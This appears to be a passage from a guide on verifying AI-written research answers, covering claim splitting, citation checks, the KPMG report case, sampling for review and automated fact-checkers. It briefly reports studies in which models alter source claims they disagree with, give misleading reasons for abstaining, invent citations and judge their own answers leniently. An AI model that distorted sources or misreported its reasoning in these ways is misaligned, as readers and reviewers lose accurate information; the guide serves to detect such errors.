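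Without the extra option, the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right. Guessing would give 50%, so they could probably solve about a third of these questions and guessed the rest. Yet when Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the answers cited a problem with the question.

A bare "unknown" is hard to interpret. It is more useful for the model to leave the table cell blank and name the missing item, such as "no source gives Southport's definition of burglary", because a person can check that. The lack of a passage supporting a claim also doesn't prove the claim false. Southport's figure may include shops even if no document mentions them.

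### When the model changes what a source says

Telling a model to use only the supplied sources doesn't always work. Google Cloud warns developers that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a document contradicts it, and suggests stating that the supplied text is the only source of truth.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models alter claims they have been trained to reject. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. When asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 66.7% of the conflicting documents, 32.3 percentage points fewer than the others. Llama 3.1 70B did so for 69.6%, and for only 54.3% when it had to reason step by step first. Changes to the prompt did not solve the problem.

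The rates would be much lower for ordinary documents, because many of the test documents presented misinformation or social prejudice as the finding of a large study. Some failures, such as refusals, were also easy to notice. When the researchers asked directly for summaries of political and historical claims on which the models had no firm view, the summaries were mostly faithful. The risk is therefore small with burglary figures but larger when someone compares what different leaflets claim about vaccines. Exact quotations help here too, because a claim the model has altered won't match the source.

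### When a simple question does not need this

The full procedure makes sense when an answer depends on several facts from different documents and a mistake would matter. A single obscure fact needs a source and a quotation, but no linking claim. Looking up a well-known fact, such as the capital of Hungary or the year the Eiffel Tower opened, is faster than filling in a table.

A table can also save time later. In the human check of Hirsch and colleagues' method, an annotator took about 10 minutes to judge one sentence against the material the agent had received. At that rate, 30 sentences would take five hours, and saving two minutes per sentence would make up for an hour spent on the table. Those annotators had a lot of material to search, so most checks should be quicker and the saving smaller.

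For many questions, it's enough to have the model write each fact, with its source, before it answers. To compare the ages of the Brooklyn Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, for example, it would write both dates before saying which is older.

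## Reviewing an answer step by step

A reviewer often gets a finished report without an evidence table and has to work back from the prose to the facts. The review has nine steps, and their order matters because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything, and a comparison can't be right if one of its figures is wrong.

1. Decide which statements the reader will rely on.
2. Mark the component claims and the linking claims.
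3. Confirm that each cited source exists.
4. Confirm that it supports the exact claim.
5. Check that linked facts share the same entity, date, unit and population.
6. Redo the calculations.
7. Test the causes and generalisations.
8. Search for evidence that the answer leaves out or that contradicts it.
9. Correct, qualify or reject each claim that fails.

The first step, finding the high-stakes claims, saves the most time later. A claim is high-stakes if the reader would do something differently if it were false, and so is every fact it depends on. A report on a proposed merger might contain 60 claims, but the directors may act on only four of them, including those about the target company's debt and the expected savings.

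### Splitting the text into claims

A list of claims is easier to check than a paragraph, but splitting the paragraph carelessly can change its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes three criteria for a good list.

The first test is *entailment*, which means that if the original text is true, every claim on the list must be true. A claim that adds something to the original fails this test.

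The second is *coverage*, which means that the list should include everything in the text that someone could verify and leave out what nobody could. For the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good list has one claim for the number of stars and one for the number of stripes. A list that describes an "iconic" flag with "numerous" stars and stripes is a bad one, because it omits both numbers and includes an opinion.

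The third is *decontextualisation*, which means that each claim makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning. Suppose John Smith defends government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense alone, but a checker who finds that he opposes regulation in healthcare might wrongly mark it false. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest asking whether the missing context could change the verdict, and the claim can stay short if it couldn't.

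Claims don't have to be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting them. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, one about each state, but someone could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Very fine splitting may also make checking less accurate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of splitting text before an automated checker judges it. The checker scored 65.5 out of 100 with FActScore's instructions, which produced about 23 claims per text, and 71.8 with the paper's own method, which produced about eight. In that method, a model lists the relations in each sentence, such as cause, time, comparison and negation, before extracting claims. That step may not explain the improvement,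 because without extra training the method scored about 69, as did an older set of instructions that also produced about eight claims.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives clearer evidence of what happens when a checker ignores the relations between facts. Zheng and colleagues built the MontageLie benchmark from summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the events in each summary but changing their order to imply different causes. In one example, a man is violent before his partner leaves him, but the reordered version suggests that he became violent because she went out with someone else.

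They then measured how often a checker rated the true version above the rearranged one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, so checking the facts one by one was no better than guessing. The same model reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once.

A reviewer should mark the claims that link facts before splitting the answer into separate claims. Words such as "because", "after", "than", "therefore" and "all" usually signal a linking claim. The reviewer lists each linking claim on its own line, beside the component claims it depends on. Some links have no such word. For example, two sentences may use the same name for two different people, which implies that they are one person. It therefore also helps to ask what each paragraph leads the reader to conclude.

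A reviewer who splits an answer into separate facts should keep each fact's conditions with it. *TriQua* (2026), a method for splitting text, keeps qualifiers with the fact they modify and tests whether relative times and comparisons are clear. For example, "Sales were higher last year" should become something like "Sales were higher in 2025 than in 2024".

Claims that contain numbers need finer splitting. The instructions in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) split "1,524 of 3,223 cases, or 47%" into three claims, so that someone can reproduce each figure separately. They keep a margin of error with its estimate, and they list a comparison separately only if it adds information beyond the numbers. But a reviewer should list every comparison, because an answer can give two dates correctly and still get their order wrong.

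Some sentences are ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one. Their system leaves such a sentence unsplit if the context doesn't settle the meaning. A reviewer should also leave it unsplit and ask for a rewrite, since choosing the reading that happens to be true would hide the ambiguity from the next reader.

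### Confirming that the source exists

The reviewer should open every link and compare the title, authors, publisher and date with the real record. Searching for the title alone isn't enough, because a reference can list a real paper under authors who don't exist. According to Fortune (2026), the detection company GPTZero found such references in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

A dead link may be invented, or it may lead to a real page that has moved or closed. Rao and colleagues counted all links that failed to open, whatever the reason, and found rates of 5% to 18% across ten systems. In a second test, with 168,021 links from three models, 8.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

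The Wayback Machine can help to tell whether a dead link once worked or was invented. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had an archived copy, so those pages had once existed. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search had one. A missing copy doesn't prove that a link was invented, because the archive never saved some real pages. Trying the link in an ordinary browser can also help, because some sites block automated visits. Rao and colleagues checked pages that had blocked their program, and nearly all of them opened in a browser.

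Models can do much of this work themselves. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and looks for archived copies. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, blocked visits and slow sites.

If a cited page won't open, the claim is unverified rather than false. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, makes the same distinction in its instructions for checking citations. A claim can be true even when its source is invented. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests financial research, describes a report that correctly valued Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a page that apparently never existed. The reviewer should replace such a citation with a real source or remove the claim.

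A real source can also contradict the claim it is cited for. Another report in the same benchmark stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the regulator's own page on the case. That page exists, but it gives the closing date as 3 November.

### Confirming that the source supports the claim

Real pages that don't support the claim seem to be much more common than dead links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models with web search, using questions from a set of 130. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A model made the last two judgements. These are five of the results:

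| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links opened in all but one of 2,159 checks (100.0% after rounding), and nearly all led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the citations passed the final check. So a reader who clicks a few links and glances at the pages would probably be reassured.

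The scoring in the last column may be too harsh. The judge failed any citation it was uncertain about. It also compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages could fail against both. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. Newer models may also do better. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points between relevance and support.

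Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models confuse facts when they have more pages to combine. Part of the fall could come from the scoring, if more searching leads to more sentences that draw on several pages. In either case, an answer with a long list of relevant sources needs at least as much checking as one with a short list.

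The reviewer has to work out which citation belongs to the sentence before judging whether the cited source supports it. Hirsch and colleagues told their annotators to look at earlier sentences and the reference list as well as the citation marker in the sentence itself.

The reviewer then finds the passage and compares it with the claim, word by word if necessary. Under the rules for annotators in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a text supports a fact only if it states or unambiguously implies that fact, with no extra assumptions. The scope, certainty, comparison group and time frame must also match. For example, a trial reporting that a drug "may reduce" headaches compared with a placebo doesn't support a claim that the drug reduces headaches, or that it works better than aspirin.

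Under the rules in *CompareDR*, a source that supports only one part of a claim gives partial support. Two sources can support a claim together, but the reviewer must not fill in a missing premise. Results from different conditions don't necessarily contradict each other. The rules also treat whether the cited source supports the claim and whether other evidence does as separate questions, because a true claim may still need a new citation.

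### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve their customers. It had 45 references, all attached to short case studies. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes how the company tried to find each source and then compared the ones it could match with the claims they were supposed to support. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

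| References | Number | Support the claim | Support part of it | Don't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered, but probably traceable | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |

Most of the 28 altered references had the wrong title, and many also had the wrong author. Yet 11 of the 28 led to a source that supported the claim, compared with only one of the five accurate references. Five is a very small sample, but an accurate reference didn't guarantee an accurate claim.

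Several case studies contained the errors in combining facts described earlier. One credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with work related to Qurrent, a Swedish start-up that Verbund had invested in. Another described AI agents at the telecoms company KPN, but the "agents" in the source were people. The source for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway was a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI. One footnote seemed to be two paragraphs too late, which a reviewer could easily fix.

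GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations, and some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, it gave one reference only partial credit because the source was poor. But the Financial Times verified the false claims and contacted some of the organisations involved. In the newspaper's June 2026 article, reprinted by Swissinfo as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, the bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect". The reference for UBS was one of the five accurate ones. Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what the report said about them.

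KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated. GPTZero thinks an AI research tool produced the case studies, which would fit the pattern of errors, but KPMG had not confirmed this. Two months later, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described similar problems in reports from PwC, another large consulting firm.

### Checking the connections

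After confirming the component claims, the reviewer can check the links between them. For a comparison, the reviewer can fill in a row for each figure, as in the burglary table. If the dates, units or populations differ, the reviewer needs to convert a figure or find a better one.

Reviewers should redo calculations from the numbers in the sources, because the answer may have copied one wrongly. They should also check the wording of the result, such as whether a change is in percent or percentage points. For example, the abstract of *Cited but Not Verified* reports that the share of supported citations fell by about 42% on average when the models searched more. That figure is in percentage points, the average of drops of 61.9 and 22.1. Relative to their starting values, the shares fell by 79% and 28%, or 53% on average.

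When an answer says that one thing caused another, the reviewer should look for a passage that states this and check what evidence supports it. An experiment with a comparison group is usually stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure. If there are only before-and-after figures, the reviewer can ask what else changed at the same time, and whether the same thing happened in places without the supposed cause.

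A generalisation should cover only the cases that support it, unless another source justifies extending it. Looking for one clear exception is often a quicker way to test it than collecting more examples that agree.

### Looking for what is missing

Checking every claim in an answer can't reveal a fact that the answer leaves out. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, deal with this by making a list of facts from documents about the question. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for its importance to the topic. The ratings are then combined into one weight per fact, and the answer's score is

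weighted recall = total weight of the facts included ÷ total weight of all the facts

Suppose three facts have weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. An answer that omits only the first covers two-thirds of the facts but scores 50%. Jafari and colleagues tested mostly small and older models, so their results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is easy to adapt.

Before rereading the answer, a reviewer can write down the five or so facts that a good answer would need, then check whether the answer includes them. The list should come from the sources or from someone who knows the subject, because a list made from the answer will have the same gaps.

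A reviewer looking for contrary evidence should start with the cited sources, especially their sections on limitations and exceptions, and can then search for the opposite conclusion and for later corrections or updates. The automated checker built by Huang and colleagues first searches widely and summarises what it finds, then queries each document for details left out of the summaries. A human reviewer who has read only abstracts should likewise check the full texts with detailed questions, since a condition that changes the conclusion may appear only there.

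### Correcting, qualifying or rejecting

If a source gives the right figure, the reviewer can correct the claim. If the evidence supports only a narrower claim, the reviewer should qualify the original, for example by limiting it to a date or a group of people. If no evidence supports the claim, the reviewer should delete it or say that the question is open.

The reviewer then has to check how each change affects the rest of the text. In the bus fleet example, deleting the invented 18% but keeping the comparison would have left the error in place. A corrected sentence is also a new claim, so it needs the same checks as the old one, particularly if a model wrote it.

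### A worked review

The sources and the briefing below are invented. A council officer in Southport asks a model whether the city should collect recycling every week, and gives it three sources.

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| A. Northtown council's waste report for 2024 | "Households recycled 45% of their waste, up from 38% in 2022. We changed from fortnightly to weekly recycling collections in April 2023." |
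| B. Southport council's waste report for 2022 | "Households recycled 42% of their waste." |
| C. Regional waste survey for 2024 | "Southport's 50,000 households have fortnightly recycling collections, which cost £48 per household a year. A weekly service there would cost £62. The city's households recycled 48% of their waste. Nine of the region's 24 councils collect weekly." |

The model writes this briefing:

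> Southport's 50,000 households have fortnightly recycling collections (C), and in 2022 they recycled 42% of their waste (B). Nine of the region's 24 councils collect weekly instead (C). Northtown changed from fortnightly to weekly collections in April 2023 (A). The results in Northtown have been impressive. Its households recycled 38% of their waste in 2022 and 45% in 2024 (A), a rise of 7 percentage points. Weekly collections caused this rise, and Northtown now recycles a larger share of its household waste than Southport. A weekly service in Southport would cost £62 per household a year, compared with £48 now (C). That is an extra £14 per household, or £700,000 a year. Since Northtown has already shown that weekly collections work, Southport should adopt them too.

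The officer will rely mainly on the recommendation, so the reviewer marks it as high-stakes, along with the cause, the comparison and the cost.

| Claim | Type | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southport has 50,000 households with fortnightly collections | Component | Supported | C |
| Southport's households recycled 42% in 2022 | Component | Supported | B |
| Nine of 24 councils collect weekly | Component | Supported | C |
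| Northtown changed to weekly collections in April 2023 | Component | Supported | A |
| Northtown's households recycled 38% in 2022 and 45% in 2024 | Component | Supported | A |
| The two services cost £62 and £48 per household | Component | Supported | C |
| Northtown's rate rose by 7 percentage points | Linking (calculation) | Supported | 45 − 38 = 7 |
| Weekly collections caused the rise | Linking (cause) | Unsupported | A reports both events but gives no cause. Southport's rate rose by 6 points without weekly collections. |
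| Northtown recycles a larger share than Southport | Linking (comparison) | Contradicted | The 45% is for 2024 and the 42% is for 2022. C gives 48% for Southport in 2024. |
| The change would cost £14 more per household, or £700,000 | Linking (calculation) | Supported | 62 − 48 = 14, and 14 × 50,000 = 700,000 |
| Southport should adopt weekly collections | Linking (recommendation) | Unsupported | It depends on the claim about the cause |

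Someone who checked only the citations would have found nothing wrong, because every cited fact is correct. The 48% figure that reverses the comparison is in source C, which the briefing cites for other facts. The figure also weakens the claim about the cause, because recycling rose almost as much in a city that hadn't changed its collections.

The reviewer might correct the text like this:

> Southport's 50,000 households have fortnightly recycling collections (C). Nine of the region's 24 councils collect weekly (C), and Northtown changed to weekly collections in April 2023 (A). Northtown's households recycled 38% of their waste in 2022 and 45% in 2024 (A). Southport's recycled 42% in 2022 (B) and 48% in 2024 (C). If all three sources measure recycling in the same way, Southport recycled the larger share in both years. Northtown's rate rose by one percentage point more than Southport's,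 but the sources do not show whether weekly collections had any effect. A weekly service in Southport would cost an extra £14 a year per household, or £700,000 in total (calculated from C), and the sources do not show that it would increase recycling.

The new version has no recommendation. The officer could still ask for one, but it would need evidence from cities that changed their collections and similar cities that didn't.

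### How much to check

A short briefing can have every claim checked, but a report with several hundred claims may be too long for that. The obvious shortcut is to check a random sample. If a share e of the claims is wrong and the reviewer checks n of them, the chance of finding no errors is about

(1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would need to check 59 claims, or 299 if only 1% are wrong.

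The formula assumes a very long text. In a report with 100 claims, five of them wrong, 20 checks miss all five about 32% of the time, and 45 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample should be random, because reviewers tend to pick claims that look odd, and a hallucination usually looks plausible.

A report can contain many errors even if a random sample of its claims has none. If 14% of all claims were wrong, 20 random checks would still find no errors about 5% of the time. A sample that does find an error can show that the report is bad, but correcting that error leaves most of the others in the text.

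Every linking claim needs checking, partly because there are usually fewer of them than component claims. Suppose a report has 90 component claims, one of them wrong, and 10 linking claims, four of them wrong, for an overall error rate of 5%. A random sample of 20 claims will contain only two linking claims on average, and it will miss all four bad ones about 40% of the time. A reviewer who checks all 10 linking claims and 10 component claims makes the same number of checks but examines every bad link. Linking claims take longer to check because each involves at least two facts, but the report's conclusions usually depend on them.

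High-stakes claims need full checks for a different reason. Errors in them cost much more than other errors, but a random sample is no more likely to include them than any other claim. If a claim has a 3% chance of being wrong and an error would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £300, which is much more than ten minutes of checking would cost. For a date in a background paragraph, the same ten minutes may cost more than the error would.

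### When to stop

These rules are a reasonable starting point, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

| Stakes | Check in full | Sample from the rest | Stop when | If a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as notes for one's own use | The main conclusion and every claim it depends on | None | Those claims hold | Correct it and check the rest of the paragraph. After a second error, use the rules for medium stakes. |
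| Medium, such as an internal report or an article | Whether each source exists, all linking claims, and all claims the reader will act on | 20 claims, spread across the sections | The sample has no errors | Correct it, check the rest of that section, and draw 20 more claims. If the second sample has an error too, check everything. |
| High, such as medical, legal or safety decisions | Every claim, with a search for omitted and contrary evidence | None | Every claim has passed or been removed, and a second person has confirmed the linking claims | Correct it and recheck everything that depends on it. If the main conclusion fails, reject the draft. |

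For medium stakes, the sample is meant to catch reports with many errors. If 20% of the remaining claims are wrong, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include an error, but if 5% are wrong, the report will pass about a third of the time. That may be acceptable, because the reviewer has already checked the claims that matter most. A reviewer who wants more assurance can check 59 claims, but at ten minutes each, that would take nearly ten hours instead of about three and a half.

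If several of the first linking claims fail, or the main sources turn out not to exist, repairing the text may take longer than starting again from real sources. The reviewer can then stop early, put the facts that passed in an evidence table and ask for a new draft.

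## How well people and automated checkers find these errors

Experts can overlook errors even in answers about their own work. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the ten scientists had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them, including three questions that covered all the papers together. In a two-hour session, the scientists first criticised the model's answers freely, then went through a list of 34 questions about possible errors.

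Some of the answers cited papers with invented authors, journals or page numbers. Only one scientist reported this in the first part. With the inventory, eight did, according to the paper's results table, though the text names only five. The researchers suggest that the scientists didn't expect this kind of error and found references tedious to check in the time they had.

The inventory may not explain all of the improvement, because the scientists were reviewing the answers for a second time and no comparison group did a second review without it. It also helped little with errors that scientists already look for, since all ten had noticed misreadings of their papers before they saw it. They found its 34 questions tiring, so a short list of the things people tend to skip might work better.

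Reviewers who have no particular reason to expect an error may do even worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw researchers had inserted.

### Experts with and without evidence from a checker

Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those that their specialists checked, and 120 of the 143 contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although the reports were in their own fields. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 errors, and possibly as many as 56.

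Specialists did much better when judging someone else's evidence. In each of three further rounds, an AI agent checked the claims and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. The specialist then decided which case was stronger. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9% as the agents became more capable. Specialists switched to the right answer about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and gave way only about 17% of the time when they had been right and the agent was wrong.

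Some of the gain probably came from the specialists spending more time on the same claims, and there was no comparison group that rechecked its work without an agent. The three extra rounds took only 34.5% of the total expert time, because the specialists looked just at disputed claims.

### When explanations mislead the reviewer

People can also rely too much on a checker and accept its wrong verdicts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Their automated checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of paid online raters and compared the groups on the 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was lowest.

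Without help, raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the checker had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. With search results and quoted evidence, the first figure rose to 79.3% and the second to 64.0%, though the second increase could be chance. When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they correctly judged 86% of the sentences it had got right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those it had got wrong, which suggests that a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not it is right.

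*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern when people judged AI answers about a PDF document. They accepted more answers, including synthesised ones, when they had a language model's explanation as well as the document. When they had retrieved passages instead of the explanation, they accepted fewer answers and tended to be too sceptical.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw two candidate answers from a model for each of 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing two candidates may do less harm than seeing one confident verdict, but the study didn't test that comparison.

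How much reviewers benefit from help also depends on their skill. By a later stage of the Google DeepMind study, practice had raised the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence then made no measurable difference on the uncertain sentences, and the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made the raters less accurate.

### How automated checkers work

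Most automated checkers follow the same four steps. Suppose a report states that Northtown changed to weekly recycling collections in 2023 and recycled 45% of its waste in 2024.

1. The checker splits the sentence into two claims, one about the collections and one about the recycling rate.
2. It searches the web or a set of documents for evidence about each claim.
3. It tests whether the evidence entails (guarantees the truth of) the claim. A passage about weekly collections in Southport would fail this test.
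4. It combines the verdicts. FActScore reports the share of claims with support, while Huang and colleagues reject a whole sentence if any part of it lacks support.

Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on 621 claims from research reports:

| Checker | Evidence it reads | Model | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Search snippets | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 37.0% |
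| SAFE | Search snippets | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | Web research by an agent | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Documents, with follow-up questions about details | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Documents, with follow-up questions about details | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored higher than both checkers that read only snippets. Both rejected most of the supported claims, probably because the evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document. GPT-Researcher's scores imply that it accepted too many claims, including more than two-thirds of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 accepted only about a fifth of the unsupported claims.

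The test may favour DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own system, because the specialists settled the final labels after seeing its evidence. The system is also fairly expensive, at $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that a checker's score depends on which claims it checks, under what conditions it judges them, and which sources count as evidence. They say existing benchmarks don't fully control these choices. Their benchmark has 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each label has a date, a source and a note of how important the claim is to the question. They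 tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four smaller open models.

About a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest were mostly supplementary details. All six models were less accurate on the direct answers than on the details, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. When given the page containing the evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but only 67.0% on direct answers. GPT-5.1 scored 74.1% overall and 70.7% on direct answers, so choosing a checker by overall accuracy would have meant picking the one that did worse on the claims that matter most.

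The form of the evidence also changed the results. Niwa and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to supported, refuted and undecided claims. Models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they received the exact passage they needed, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among as many as ten pages. Most of that spread came from the small models, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored almost as high as they had with the exact passage.

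The small models' labels also depended heavily on the text around a claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with its evidence and date. This rose to 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. Checkers can also need the date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Without a report's date, a checker may reject a claim that was true when the report was written.

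Sometimes there is no single right verdict because the wording is ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Angela Merkel was reacting to his comments on climate change and, separately, to Brexit. The source supports only the second reading.

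Koupaee and colleagues also found that model checkers often miss errors in fluent writing. A model that has missed an error can sometimes explain it correctly when told that the summary is wrong. Their system therefore has several copies of a model debate the summary, half of which start from the position that it contains an error. The debate found more errors than a single checker did. But Jain and colleagues found that showing people two opposing AI arguments about a sentence didn't improve their accuracy.

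### Detecting a false order of events

MontageLie, the benchmark of reordered stories by Zheng and colleagues, tests how well checkers detect one kind of false link. It has 1,303 source texts, averaging about 4,200 words. Each comes with an accurate summary of about 260 words and four misleading versions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same events. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranges from 80–90% in the easiest version to 5–15% in the hardest.

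Zheng and colleagues measure checkers by AUC, the share of all possible pairs of a true summary and a false one in which the checker rates the true one higher. Ties count as half. Suppose a checker gives two true summaries 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.8 and 0.5. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Checker | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
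|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | One fact at a time | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole summary | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Facts and their order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to catch these errors. It first separates events, such as a resignation, from descriptions that have no place in a sequence, such as the fact that an octopus has three hearts. It checks each of them against the source, then puts the confirmed events in order twice, once as the source has them and once as the summary has them. The score is

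DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, O is the share of event pairs in the same order in both lists, and α is the share of facts that are events. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but 7 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. O is then 0.75, and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. FActScore would give the same summary 1.

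DoveScore beat FActScore by nearly 15 points with the same model, so checking the order of events helps. But it was only one point better than asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole summary, and slightly worse on the hardest versions. Its main advantage may be that it can show a reviewer which events are out of order. It doesn't check other links between facts, such as comparisons or totals.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do much better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) covers a different task, finding contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers. It reports that current AI review systems performed relatively poorly, even though some of the insertions were easy to spot. In a sample of 50 insertions, human raters thought that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them.

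### Asking the same model or a different one

The simplest review is to ask the model to check its own answer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared this with other kinds of review on 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 had written the texts and then inserted 150 errors. The first two reviewers in the table worked in the conversation that had produced the text, while the last four saw only the text, in a new session.

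| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

On a score that combines the two columns, only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from a new session with Claude, and it scored worse. Repeating "check your work" in the same conversation therefore seems to be a poor use of time.

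Two separate reviews together found more errors than a single review. Two new sessions with Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one with Claude and one with GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But on the 29 texts that allowed a fair comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, close to the mixed pair's 57%. The mixed pair may therefore have found more than the Claude pair because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model.

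The figures are rough for other reasons too. The texts were in Korean, and a program matched each reported problem to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords. In one set of runs, 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the planted errors listed in those reviews. The program also counted real errors as false alarms if they weren't among the planted ones.

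Other evidence suggests that models judge their own answers too leniently. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images, and each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own.

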